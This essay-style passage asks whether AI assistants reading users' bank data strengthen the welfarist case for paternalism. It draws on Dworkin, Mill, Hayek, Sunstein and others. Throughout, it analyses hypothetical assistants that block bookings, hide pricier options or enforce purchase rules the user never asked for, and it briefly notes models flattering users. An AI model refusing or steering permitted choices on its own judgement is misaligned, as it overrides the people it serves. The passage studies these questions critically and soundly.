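# Does better-informed AI revive the welfarist case for paternalism?

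## Paternalism, welfare and the two objections AI is said to answer

Paternalism is interfering with or steering a person's choice for their own good, without their having asked for it. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets is paternalistic if its purpose is to protect the riders. A doctor acts paternalistically by keeping a diagnosis from a patient to spare them distress, as does a husband who hides the sleeping pills from his depressed wife. Philosophers have argued since at least the nineteenth century about whether and when such acts are permissible.

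The welfarist case for paternalism holds that it is right when, and because, it makes the person's life go better overall. Critics have long raised two objections. The knowledge objection is that outsiders don't know enough about a person's circumstances and aims to choose well for that person. The fallibility objection is that paternalists have their own biases and interests and make their own errors, so their corrections may be worse than the mistakes they are meant to fix.

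Both objections date from a time when the paternalist was a government, a doctor or a relative. AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that answer in ordinary language and increasingly carry out tasks, can now draw on a user's bank records, saved notes and past conversations. No official ever had that much information about one citizen, so the welfarist case for paternalism is open again.

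Suppose an assistant manages a user's spending. She earns $110,000 a year, has linked her bank accounts, and has mentioned she wants to buy a car early next year. She also eats out a lot. What may the assistant do about the eating out?

### What counts as paternalism

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y when X interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, does so without Y's consent, and does so only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's good. Suppose an AI assistant blocks a user's restaurant booking because she has spent too much on dinners this month, and she never asked it to check her spending. This meets all three conditions. If she set up the block herself, the second condition fails. If the provider (the company that trains or operates the assistant and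 sets its rules) blocks the booking to push a partner's delivery service, the third condition fails, and the block is ordinary commercial manipulation.

Acting "without consent" is a weaker condition than acting "against someone's will", and the difference matters more for software than for helmet laws. People who don't know they are being influenced have neither agreed nor refused, and Dworkin counts influencing them as acting without consent. An assistant that lists cheap restaurants first without telling the user would meet this condition. It is harder to say whether the order of a list interferes with the user's liberty, since the user can still book any restaurant, and Dworkin admits that the interference condition is the trickiest of the three. But a definition that covered only blocked choices would leave out most of what an assistant does, so the definition should also cover steering.

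Steering became a topic of its own in 2003, when the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein began to defend what they called libertarian paternalism. Their tool was the nudge, a feature of the way choices are laid out that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing the economic incentives. For example, a cafeteria puts the healthy food at eye level, or an employer enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Sunstein has since proposed "choice engines", tools that use information about a person to point them to the options that suit them. Thaler and Sunstein also argue that some layout is inevitable, since the food has to sit somewhere. An assistant likewise has to name some restaurant first, but this influence need not be paternalistic. The assistant could sort by distance, or by whatever the user said she wanted. It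 becomes paternalistic when it sorts by an estimate of her own good that she did not ask for.

Dworkin's terms also separate weak paternalism from strong. A weak paternalist interferes only with means that are likely to defeat the person's own ends, and so would force a seat belt on someone who prefers safety to convenience. A strong paternalist would also override the ends themselves, for example by making a motorcyclist wear a helmet when they sincerely prefer the wind in their hair. If the user wants the car and is spending the deposit on takeaways, holding back the takeaways is weak paternalism. Holding her to the savings plan is strong paternalism if she would rather have the dinners than the car. Her bank statement would look the same in both cases, so it can't show which kind of paternalism this is.

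In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes judgements that are mistaken by a standard within the person's own evaluative outlook, including her "true" or "ideal" self, from those mistaken by a standard wholly outside it. Suppose the user says after a bad week that she no longer cares about the car, while months of earlier messages suggest that she does. An assistant that kept her to the plan would be overriding her stated end on the basis of her own values. Close modelling of individuals is well suited to this internal kind of correction, which she would also find the hardest to dispute because all the evidence is about her.

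Soft and hard paternalism differ over whether interference may continue once the person understands the situation. In the standard example, from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, someone is about to walk across a damaged bridge and there is no way to warn them. A soft paternalist would hold them back only long enough to find out whether they know about the damage, while a hard paternalist would sometimes keep holding them even if they do. If the spending assistant tells her that the rent leaves her account on Thursday and asks "book anyway?", that is among the softest interventions possible. Refusing to book after she says yes would be hard paternalism.

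Advice that a person asks for is not paternalism, however blunt. Dworkin writes that any sensible view has to separate good done to people at their request from good thrust upon them. But people often make vague requests. Someone who asks an AI assistant to "help me save a bit more" clearly allows it to draw up a budget, but much less clearly allows it to turn down a dinner in July.

### Three accounts of welfare

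Judging whether someone is better off requires a measure of well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry defines welfarism as the view that well-being is the only value, so freedom, honesty and other goods matter only as far as they make lives go better. Welfarism doesn't specify what well-being is. The usual division of theories of well-being into three kinds comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes his definitions but argues for a more expansive taxonomy.

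On the experience account, or hedonism, the best thing for someone is whatever would make their life happiest. The assistant would have to weigh how the dinners feel against how the money worries feel, and guess how much pleasure owning a car would bring. The dinners could easily turn out to make the person happier than the car would.

On the preference account, what is best for someone is what would best fulfil their desires over their whole life. Enjoyment has no special standing, and a wish the user will hold for ten years can outweigh one she holds on Friday evening. Many versions count only the desires a person would still have if they were well informed and had thought carefully. A person's considered choice is what they would choose under those conditions.

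On the objective account, some things are good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them. Health, friendship and knowledge are common candidates. This account suits strong paternalism because it allows that the user's ends might be poor ones. It can also count against paternalism, because deciding for oneself may be one of these goods. Dworkin points out that if being respected as an independent agent is part of a person's good, then whether interference leaves them better off is partly a question about values, which measurements of income or health cannot settle.

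### The argument, and where the objections strike

Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, sums up the welfarist case as the thought that nothing counts against stopping someone's self-inflicted harm when one is able to stop it.

1. People make predictable mistakes about what will serve their own welfare.
2. Someone else can identify the mistake and the better option.
3. Correcting the mistake costs the person less than it gains them.
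4. Therefore someone else should correct it.

The step from 3 to 4 depends on welfarism. If well-being is the only value, only the balance of costs and gains can count against the conclusion. Kantians reject the step because they hold that one must respect another adult's rational agency whatever the benefit. Dworkin also calls it very implausible that a benefit to the person is always enough to justify interference, since that ignores the means. No amount of data about the user can answer these objections. People who raise the knowledge and fallibility objections, by contrast, can accept the step and dispute the premises.

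A little notation shows where. Let *p* be the chance that a correction is right, *G* the gain if it is, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *C* the cost of the interference itself, including irritation and whatever deciding for oneself is worth. A welfarist should step in only when

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L* + *C*.

If a right correction gains 100 units, a wrong one loses 100, and interfering itself loses 20, then *p* has to exceed 0.6 for a net gain. The knowledge objection challenges premise 2 on the grounds that *p* is low because the outsider lacks facts. The fallibility objection is that *p* stays low even when the outsider has the facts, because the outsider reasons badly or wants something else, and that the resulting losses can be large. It challenges both premise 2 and premise 3. Neither objection disputes premise 1, since someone can think that people are terrible with money and still expect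 an outsider to do worse.

Mill gave both objections their classic form in *On Liberty* (1859). Even quite unremarkable people, he wrote, can know their own feelings and circumstances in ways "immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by any one else". Society, by contrast, has to act on general presumptions. These may be false, and even the true ones are liable to misfire when people who see a case only from outside apply them to it. Mill's fallibility point follows a few pages later, and he thought it the strongest argument of all: when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". In the notation above, *p* is below one half. His explanation is partly about motive. The public consults its own tastes, and strangers have only a trifling interest in how any one person's life goes. (Mill had another argument,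 about how people develop judgement by using it, which does not depend on anyone's ignorance.)

The economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) is about central planning, not paternalism, but its argument explains why outsiders' ignorance might be so hard to remedy. Hayek distinguished scientific knowledge from "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as that of a shipper who fills half-empty steamers or an estate agent who lives on temporary opportunities. He argued that this knowledge cannot reach a central authority as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and those differences may determine the right decision. He concluded that decisions must stay with the "man on the spot", and added that people use resources for ends whose relative importance only they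 know.

A bank's "dining" category is a statistic in this sense. It groups a takeaway ordered after a tiring day with dinner for a sister who visits once a year. An assistant can instead read each transaction and ask the user about it. Hayek allowed that a person's particular knowledge can be put to use if decisions depending on it "are made with his active coöperation", and a good conversation about a budget meets that condition. His argument therefore applies most strongly to a paternalistic assistant, which acts without asking.

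Another version of the objections applies to policies rather than single acts. As Arneson reports it, a policy of allowing paternalism usually hurts people more than it helps them, or at least helps them less than a flat ban would. In Dworkin's entry, the claim is that if nobody can tell good interventions from bad ones in advance, it is better to have no rule permitting them. Better information could help most in answering this version. An assistant would need to pick out the cases in which *p* is high and leave the rest alone, but it would not need to be right about people in general.

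### How an assistant comes to know its user

AI can learn about a user's finances most directly through a connected account. In May, OpenAI announced in *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) that US subscribers on the Pro plan could link accounts at more than 12,000 institutions through the intermediary Plaid and let ChatGPT read their balances, transactions, investments and debts. Anthropic followed on 5 November with a similar feature for Claude. Keverenge's *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini can also analyse spending, through Google Wallet.

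These records are detailed but have some odd gaps. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026) reports that Claude can read up to 24 months of transactions from as many as 16 banks. For a credit card or a loan, it can read the balance but not the interest rate. Whether the user should clear her card before saving for a car depends largely on that rate, so she would have to supply it herself. Balances may also be a day or two older than the bank's own, so Claude may not know the exact state of her finances at a given moment.

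The second route is memory. If the user mentions that she is saving for a car or owes her parents money, ChatGPT can store the remark as a "financial memory" and use it in later conversations. She can view and delete these entries. The third route is inference. A user who asks how redundancy pay works has revealed something about her job without stating it, and the model's later replies in that conversation can reflect it. This route is the hardest to check, because a guess that only changes the order or tone of an answer leaves no entry for her to view or delete.

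OpenAI published two sample answers to the same request for help with saving. The difference between them is close to the one Mill drew between general presumptions and the individual case. The answer without account data recommends cutting takeaways from five a week to two and looking for forgotten subscriptions. The answer with account data names the user's own spending categories and sets caps of $450 a month for dining and $300 for shopping.

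The second answer is better informed, but its arithmetic is wrong. The sample shows about $1,620 spent on dining and drinks over the fourteen weeks from 1 February to 9 May. That is roughly $500 a month, so a $450 cap would save about $50, not the $150 to $250 listed in the plan. The savings on shopping and transport are also overstated. Based on the listed spending, the five cuts would save between $240 and $350 a month in total, against about $705 in the plan. The plan also has the user move $500 a month into savings before anything else. Perhaps her latest months ran well above the average, which would close some of the gap. Still, OpenAI chose to publish this sample, and it shows how the knowledge objection can weaken while the fallibility objection remains as strong as before. More than 50 finance professionals did help OpenAI evaluate the feature, and its default model at launch scored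 79 out of 100 on the resulting benchmark. But that score measures the quality and accuracy of answers, not whether users end up better off.

### When help becomes paternalism

ChatGPT's and Claude's finance features can read accounts but cannot move money. On 13 November, OpenAI separately introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) pay for purchases (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). For now, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves each purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the company expects users to delegate more over time.

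Requiring the user to approve each purchase stops an agent from buying what she does not want, but it does not stop the agent from leaving out options she might have wanted. Suppose she asks for somewhere to eat near work. The assistant might rank a noodle bar first because of her dining budget, or it might leave expensive restaurants off the list. Either would be a service if she had asked it to keep to her budget. Without that request, both are paternalistic, and withholding is more serious because she can scroll past a noodle bar but cannot choose a restaurant she does not know about. Dworkin counts withholding information that a person has a right to have as a clear case of interference.

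Discouragement is milder. Mill thought people may advise and urge someone, even against that person's wishes, as long as that person remains the final judge. By his standard, an honest reminder about the car is fine even if she didn't ask for it. Repeating it at every meal, or exaggerating how far behind she is, starts to influence her by means other than her judgement.

Refusal comes closest to coercion, but an assistant's refusal is weaker than a law because the user can still book the table herself. The more errands she has handed over to the assistant, the smaller this difference becomes. An assistant that declines a purchase because it looks fraudulent or would harm someone else is not being paternalistic towards her.

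OpenAI's sample plan includes a rule that any purchase over $75 waits 24 hours. This is ordinary advice when suggested to someone who asked for a savings plan, but the same rule would be paternalism if an agent with access to her wallet began to enforce it without her agreement.

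## The theoretical case that personalised AI could do better than rules for everyone

A 24-hour wait on purchases over $75 would help someone who shops on impulse, but it wouldn't help someone who has already spent three weeks comparing fridges, and it might make her miss the end of a sale. Governments and employers mostly have to use one label, tax or default for everybody because they can't tell the two shoppers apart. Cass Sunstein argues that AI could, in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) and at greater length in *Brave New World?* (2025). *Liberal AI* (2026) defends his idea as compatible with the liberalism of Mill and Hayek.

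### Labels that move the wrong people

Sunstein starts from evidence on warning labels on sugary drinks, calorie labels on menus, and letters about home energy use.

The drinks evidence comes from *When do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked 2,619 people to choose between 12-packs of sugary and sugar-free drinks at a range of prices, first without labels and then, for most of them, with a label next to the picture. They shipped about a fifth of the participants a pack they had chosen and took the price out of their $15 fee. Participants had earlier taken a nutrition quiz and said whether they drank sugary drinks "more often than I should". From those answers the researchers estimated that people overvalued a sugary pack by $2.56 on average.

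The labels lowered what people would pay for a pack of sugary drinks by an average of 43 cents, which would count as a success in an ordinary evaluation. But the graphic warning label's effect on people who said they "definitely" drank too much was little more than a third of its effect on everyone else. Participants also said, in answer to a hypothetical question, that they would pay an average of about $1 to keep that label off their drinks.

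In an imaginary market, some buyers ignore their health and drink too much, while the "health nuts" already drink exactly what suits them. When the government puts a warning on the bottles, the inattentive buyers don't notice it, but the health nuts worry and give up drinks they would have been right to enjoy. Average consumption falls, as the government hoped, but nobody is better off.

A label's effect on welfare therefore depends partly on how far it moves the average choice in the right direction and whether it narrows or widens the spread of people's errors. The labels in the drinks experiment widened the spread. Allcott and colleagues estimated that they would still do slightly more good than harm in a market with no soda tax. Where the government already taxed soda at the best rate, the labels would do more harm than good, because the tax would already have corrected the average error.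 When the researchers also counted how people felt about the labels, the graphic warning caused a large welfare loss, while the plain nutrition panel, which people liked, produced a large gain.

Calorie labels show a similar pattern, but with a better average result. In *Welfare effects of nudges*, Thunström (2019) ran an experiment with hypothetical restaurant meals and found that people varied widely in how the labels made them feel. According to *Incidence of an Emotional Tax*, a related paper, labels upset people with low self-control and changed their meals less, yet raised welfare overall. Sunstein's suggestion that calorie labels could make people worse off may therefore be true for some groups, but it was not true on average in the experiment.

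The energy study is the most useful for Sunstein because it includes an estimate of the gains from targeting. Allcott and Kessler (2016), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, studied about 10,000 households in upstate New York that had received letters comparing their gas use with their neighbours'. After a year, each household could choose between more letters and cheques of various sizes. In an example from the research centre J-PAL, a household that prefers four more letters and a $9 cheque to a $10 cheque values the letters at $1 or more. The average household would pay just under $3 for another year of letters, but 34% valued them at zero or less. In the published version, Allcott and Kessler (2019) estimated that a prediction algorithm could double the welfare gains by choosing who gets the letters, though they calculated this rather than testing it in a trial.

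However, accurate personal information may not always be enough to change people's choices. Allcott and colleagues also asked 1,267 car owners to choose between hypothetical leases on a car that does 23 miles per gallon and others that do 30. Some saw the official fuel costs for an average driver, and others saw costs based on their own mileage and fuel price. The personal figures should have influenced heavy drivers more, because they had more to save. The estimated difference was in that direction but far from statistically significant, and the personal label did not measurably outperform the generic ones.

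### Choice engines

If a shopper asks for a laptop that costs under $1,200 and weighs less than three pounds, one of Sunstein's choice engines might provide a short list. Choice engines need not involve AI. For example, an employer who enrols each new worker in a pension fund suited to their age is using a crude one.

Sunstein mainly targets internalities, which are costs that people's present choices impose on their future selves and that they fail to weigh. His running example is buying a car. He cites a study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues in which buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as equal to 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. Other studies he cites find that buyers pay close attention to fuel costs, so he says that present bias, the tendency to give too little weight to the future, has to be demonstrated rather than assumed.

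Where the bias is real, a government can require all cars to be more efficient. The Obama administration expected its fuel economy standards to bring $633 billion in benefits, 84% of it from drivers' savings on fuel. But such a mandate treats a commuter and someone who drives to church on Sundays in much the same way. A choice engine could recommend different models to them, based on how far each drives and what else they want from a car.

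This argument depends on how a person is related to her future self. If a thirty-year-old regards the person she will be at seventy as a stranger, it isn't clear that saving nothing for her is a mistake. Sunstein acknowledges the difficulty but assumes that they are one person, who ought to add up her well-being over her whole life with only a reasonable discount for the future.

An engine also needs a way to distinguish a mistake from an unusual taste. In *Hayekian behavioral economics*, Sunstein proposes looking at what people choose under good conditions, when they are informed, consistent, choosing actively, free of known biases and attending to everything relevant. The engine then doesn't have to rely only on its designer's opinion. But these choices are evidence about other people, and a driver who loves noisy sports cars may have different tastes from theirs.

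*Liberal AI* answers Mill and Hayek's versions of the knowledge objection by arguing that an AI engine can supply missing information and correct biases while leaving the decision with the person. Brendan McCord replies in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* that people who rarely have to choose may lose the ability to do so.

Engines vary in how much of the decision they leave to the person. One that simply lists suitable pension plans may not be paternalistic at all. Sunstein mentions a "mildly paternalistic" engine without defining it, but one that marks a plan "Best For You" and keeps the others a click away seems to qualify. A moderately paternalistic engine puts obstacles in front of poor choices, so that a worker who wants a high-fee plan has to read a warning, answer an "are you sure you want to?" query and click several times. A highly paternalistic engine forbids every plan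 except the one it rates best, or makes the others extremely hard to choose.

Sunstein wants people to keep a high degree of freedom, mainly because people care about different things. But he calls this only a presumption, which large internalities might overcome. That is a welfarist position, and its main reason for leaving people free weakens as an engine gets better at telling what each of them wants. A very accurate engine would therefore make the highly paternalistic version easier to justify.

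Sunstein concedes three dangers. An engine may be coarse, relying on a few facts such as age and income and missing a person's tastes and values. Here he cites the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, who doubt that more data would solve the problem. AI may also have biases of its own, including some that nobody has named yet. And if the people who build an engine want the user's money, they can exploit what they know about her weaknesses. *Algorithmic Harm* (Sunstein and Bar-Gill 2026) traces both the benefits and the harms of consumer algorithms largely to personalisation. Sunstein therefore wants the law to restrict hidden fees and options that are clearly worse than an available alternative.

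### What each approach assumes about mistakes

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, give a more exact account of what such a system should aim at. They write a person's error as

*ε(X)* = *D(X)* − *D\*(X)*.

Here *D* is what the person chooses and *D\** is their considered choice, given the information available at the time. *X* stands for their preferences and circumstances. If a worker saves 6% of her pay but would save 10% on careful reflection, her error is −4 percentage points. The term "reflective equilibrium" comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it for moral judgements.

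Economists who rely on revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want, assume that *ε* is zero or small enough to ignore. On that view the worker saves 6% because 6% suits her.

Someone who designs a nudge assumes that *ε* has the same sign for everybody. Automatic enrolment in a pension, for example, makes sense if nearly all workers save too little. A designer can instead assume only that the average error is large and in a known direction, and accept that the nudge will leave some people worse off.

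Recommender systems, such as those that suggest films, do allow for differences between people. They predict what someone with a given history would choose and offer it. This works if people with similar histories choose correctly on average, so that their errors are only noise. But if workers like her all save too little, the system will recommend that she save too little as well, and a more accurate system will do so more reliably.

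None of these approaches allows for both systematic mistakes and considered choices that differ from person to person. A system that did would have to infer from people's behaviour what they would want on reflection, which requires a precise theory of how people go wrong. Ludwig and colleagues admit that behavioural economics doesn't have one. Its best-known findings, such as that people weigh losses differently from gains, give the direction of mistakes but not the exact amounts a system would need to correct for them.

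### A hundred workers

To see how accurate the personalised approach has to be, suppose that 60 of 100 workers save too little by 4 percentage points of pay and 40 save too much by the same amount. Suppose also that the harm to each worker is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the harm. If nobody intervenes, the average harm is 16.

Now the employer raises everyone's saving by 4 points. The 60 undersavers now save the right amount and lose nothing. The 40 oversavers now save 8 points too much and lose 64 each, so the average loss is 25.6. The workforce is worse off on average, even though the employer correctly identified the more common mistake and fully corrected it.

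A more cautious employer would raise everyone's saving by only 0.8 points, the size of the average error. This is the best possible uniform change, but it reduces the loss only from 16 to 15.36. Almost all the loss comes from workers erring in opposite directions, and moving them all by the same amount can't change that.

An AI system that knew each worker's error exactly could reduce the loss to zero. Suppose instead that it guesses the direction of the error, is right with probability *p*, and moves each worker 4 points. A right guess leaves no loss and a wrong one leaves a loss of 64, so the average loss is 64(1 − *p*). This is below the loss of 16 without interference only if *p* is above 75%. A wrong guess adds 48 to a worker's loss and a right one removes only 16, so the system has to be right more than three times as often as it is wrong. If the annoyance of interference adds 2 to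 each worker's loss, the threshold rises to about 78%.

The system can do better by moving people less. For a shift of *s* points, the average loss is

16 − 8*s*(2*p* − 1) + *s*²,

which is lowest at *s* = 4(2*p* − 1). At that size the shift helps whenever *p* is above 50%. But to outdo the best uniform change, a system that moves everyone by the same distance has to be right more than 60% of the time. That makes sense, because telling every worker to save more would already be right for 60 out of 100.

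| What happens to saving | Average loss per worker |
|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 16 |
| Everyone saves 4 points more | 25.6 |
| Everyone saves 0.8 points more | 15.36 |
| Personal shift of 4 points, right 75% of the time | 16 |
| Personal shift of 2 points, right 75% of the time | 12 |
| Personal shift of 4 points, right 90% of the time | 6.4 |
| Personal shift of 3.2 points, right 90% of the time | 5.76 |
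| Personal shift of 4 points, always right | 0 |

The cautious version works only if its designers know how accurate the system is. Suppose it is right 60% of the time but they believe it is right 90% of the time. They would have it move each worker 3.2 points, and the average loss would be 21.12, which is worse than leaving everyone alone. At 60% accuracy, any shift larger than 1.6 points does net harm.

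The results also depend on how harm grows with the size of a mistake. If an error of 8 points were only twice as bad as an error of 4, raising everyone's saving by 4 points would reduce the average loss from 4 to 3.2, and the crude nudge would be justified after all. Squared loss seems right for a worker whom a large deduction would push into overdraft, but it may exaggerate the harm to someone with plenty of spare cash.

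### Tools instead of nudges

Even when a nudge raises saving, it may not be clear that people are better off. Ludwig and colleagues point out that the extra money has to come from somewhere. A worker might spend less on things she hardly misses, or she might run up credit card debt or stop flying home to see her ageing parents. If she doesn't know that her employer has enrolled her, she may find herself short each month and borrow. Judging whether she is better off requires knowing things like how much the visits matter to her, which payroll data won't show.

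Their preferred model is Save More Tomorrow, a programme that Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi described in 2004. Workers talked to a financial consultant about how much they could afford to save, and could commit part of their future pay rises to their pension. The programme approached 315 employees, and 286 wanted the advice. Among those who met the consultant, 28% raised their saving at once, 56% chose to start at their next pay rise and 16% chose no increase. The consultant's software usually recommended the maximum the plan allowed, but he had noticed that this made people give up, so he limited the recommended increase to 5 percentage points unless a worker was willing to go further.

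Ludwig and colleagues think AI could hold such conversations with everyone, at any time. But the example differs less from nudging than they suggest, because 84% of the workers who met the consultant made the same choice, to save more. The conversation mostly determined when they would do so and by how much.

Ludwig and colleagues want the system to help work out which way each person should go, such as whether to save more or less. Personalised nudging usually tailors only how people are nudged. A designer might send a text message to one worker and a letter to another, while pushing both to save more. Choosing the better message for each doesn't help a worker who already saves too much.

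They also want the person to stay in charge. "Interventions are done to people," they write. "People do things with tools." A tool might explain an option in plain words. New York City used to send court summonses on a confusing form, and 47% of recipients failed to appear. A redesigned form cut that rate by 7 percentage points, and a language model can now simplify a form like that in seconds. A tool might also predict something the person is bad at predicting, such as their risk of losing their job, or point out that money already spent is no reason to spend more.

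Much of this is help that people ask for, so it is not paternalism. The case for tools is therefore a strong argument for AI advice but a weaker one for AI that steers people unasked. It supports steering only if the system can estimate what people would choose on reflection well enough to act without talking to them first.

Testing this would require some way of recognising a considered choice. Ludwig and colleagues propose showing a small random sample of users different suggestions and ways of framing the decision. Choices that don't change are probably close to what those users would choose on reflection. They call this measure imperfect. One flaw is that a person who is stubbornly wrong would also pass the test.

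### Nagaraj's criticisms

In *A comment on "Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium"*, Nagaraj (2025) accepts the aim but doubts that a considered choice determines what is good for someone. A person may be satisfied with a decision after careful thought at thirty and regret it at seventy. Ludwig and colleagues exclude such cases by definition, since they judge a decision by what the person could have known at the time. Nagaraj finds this too extreme, and a survey they cite gives him some support, as more than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more. If people's later judgement counts, some of the 40 "oversavers" in the example may have been saving the right amount, and a system that lowered their contributions would have harmed them.

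He therefore asks for a rule that balances respect for people's considered preferences against intervention when errors are predictable. Neither paper supplies one. A welfarist would favour whichever produces more well-being, but would still have to decide whose assessment of well-being to use, the younger person's or the older one's.

Nagaraj also thinks the argument treats AI almost as an oracle. Real systems inherit the blind spots of the people whose data they learn from. They can agree with users at the expense of good advice, or sound so authoritative that users stop thinking for themselves. Either fault would undermine the conversation that the case for tools depends on. He suggests showing users how uncertain the system is and giving them dissenting explanations, and he notes that human coaches and therapists are useful despite being fallible.

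He also points out that people tend to value an outcome more, and regret it less, when they feel the decision was theirs. A worker who reaches 10% by her own reasoning may stick to it longer than one who accepts the same figure from an assistant. If so, the benefit of the correct figure depends partly on how she arrived at it. The formula leaves this out because it compares only the choices themselves.

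Nagaraj tested the proposal in a small simulation, with two AI agents standing in for car buyers. One had a built-in tendency to pick a luxury car against its own "reflective" preference. A general message in favour of practical cars, shown to both agents before they chose, failed to overcome this tendency, but a prompt to reflect and choose again succeeded. He calls the result encouraging but imperfect. The prompt appeared only when an agent picked the luxury car, so the experimenters had already decided which choice might be the mistake. With a real buyer, the system would have to work that out.

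## Why knowing more about a person may not reveal what is good for them

An AI assistant with ten years of someone's purchase records might predict very well which car she will buy next, but to correct her, it would also have to know whether buying that car would be a mistake. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) separates these two tasks. A forward model predicts what people will do given their preferences, while an inverse model infers what they need and want from what they do. The welfarist case for paternalism depends on inverse models, and more data does not improve them in the way it improves forward models.

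If people never made mistakes, we could infer their aims from their choices. But if they can make mistakes, their choices depend on both their aims and their errors, and we observe only the choices. The difficulty of separating aims from errors is called the identification problem.

### One habit, two explanations

Suppose a man eats ice cream at eleven most nights. An assistant could explain this in two ways:

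- Weak will: the ice cream gives him 6 units of pleasure and costs him 8 the next day, but at night he counts tomorrow's cost at half, so he compares 6 with 4 and eats.
- Considered pleasure: the ice cream gives him 6 units of pleasure and costs him 4 the next day, he counts the cost in full, and he compares 6 with 4 and eats.

On the first explanation, he loses 2 units a night and would be better off if someone emptied the freezer. On the second, he gains 2 units a night, and emptying the freezer would take that gain from him. No record of his late-night eating can show which explanation is right, because both predict the same choice every night. Both also predict the same response to a higher price, or to a lighter brand that halves the next-day harm.

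Observing what a man wants at noon would help tell the two explanations apart. The pleasure and the cost are then both in the future, so a weak-willed man discounts both by half, compares a pleasure of 3 with a cost of 4, and would rather skip the ice cream. The other man still wants it. If a man asks the assistant at noon to leave ice cream off the grocery order, weak will becomes the better explanation. But this inference assumes that his judgement at noon is the one to respect. After a good lunch, he might underrate how much he will enjoy the evening.

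### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a planner *P*, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases. Her behaviour is a policy *π*, a complete list of what she does in every situation, so

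*P*(*R*) = *π*.

They then assume that the observer knows *π* completely, which is more than any real data set could reveal, and can already predict everything she will do. Even so, every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces exactly her behaviour. The proof is to choose the planner that outputs *π* regardless of the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't help to identify what she wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write the explanation out. Three absurd explanations are among the simplest for anybody's behaviour: she wants nothing and just acts as she does, she is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she gets, or she is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite. They conjecture that a realistic account is longer than these three, because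 it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Any plausible account of her aims is also about as simple as one that reverses every aim and every bias. The result as a whole assumes a "reasonable" programming language, a notion that nobody has managed to define.

In practice, nobody thinks that the man at the freezer hates ice cream and eats it out of perfect perversity. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions" about what humans tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. They argue that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. The theorem therefore does not rule out one person knowing what is good for another. An AI system can identify it too, but only as well as its assumptions allow. Language models have probably absorbed many such assumptions from human writing, and these would rule out the perverse explanations. But they would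 not settle the ice cream case, because sensible people could accept either account of it.

### Rizzo and Whitman's reply to Sunstein

In *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, Rizzo and Whitman (2021) make a more practical argument against Sunstein's proposal to learn what is good for people from their informed and unbiased choices. They object that he says what planners should do with the relevant facts but assumes planners can get them. They argue that much of the necessary knowledge depends on context, some is tacit, and some does not exist yet.

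A bias may appear in one setting and vanish or reverse in another. In one study, 29% of people gave too much weight to the present in choices about money, while 37% gave too much weight to the future. With food, the figures were 15% and 7%. Biases can also offset each other. Someone who undervalues future rewards will make too little effort, but if she is also overconfident about what her effort will achieve, she may end up making about the right amount. Correcting only the overconfidence would then leave her worse off. People also have their own methods of self-control, which outsiders can easily misread. Someone who eats dessert every weekend may seem to keep breaking her diet, even though her plan allows weekend desserts.

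An assistant can overcome much of this. Rizzo and Whitman were writing about government policy, which they said has to be "one-size-fits-all", but the AI choice engines that Sunstein later proposed can treat each person differently. An assistant with months of grocery orders could detect that the desserts appear only on Saturdays and ask the user about them. Rizzo and Whitman also report that biases vary more within demographic groups than between them, which is a reason to use data on individuals instead of rules based on age or income.

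Tacit knowledge is harder to obtain than knowledge a person can put into words. For example, a factory manager may have a loose sense of how fast she could raise output and what that would do to morale, but could describe it to others only very vaguely. A user might similarly sense that another month of strict budgeting would make her give up. Asking her may not reveal this, though an assistant might learn something from the last two budgets she abandoned.

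The hardest cases are those in which the person has not made up her mind. If the ice cream eater is patient at noon and impatient at night, Rizzo and Whitman would say that the inconsistency doesn't show which attitude is correct. An outsider could remove it by making him patient all day, impatient all day, or something in between. Hands (2021) supports them in *Libertarian Paternalism*, arguing that the "true preferences" nudging is supposed to serve must be stable and independent of context, which excludes preferences that people construct as they choose or revise as they learn. An AI system can't discover a preference that is still forming, and asking the user how much the car matters to her may help to form it.

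*Better than they know themselves?* (2023) argues that people's partial and biased view of themselves is essential to who they are, so an algorithm that bypasses it may outperform their self-knowledge without understanding them better. A welfarist can accept this, because a paternalist has to make the user's life go better but doesn't have to understand her as she understands herself.

### What proxy measures miss

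A provider cannot observe welfare directly, so it has to train and judge its system on a proxy it can measure, such as clicks or viewing time. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how these proxies can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare.

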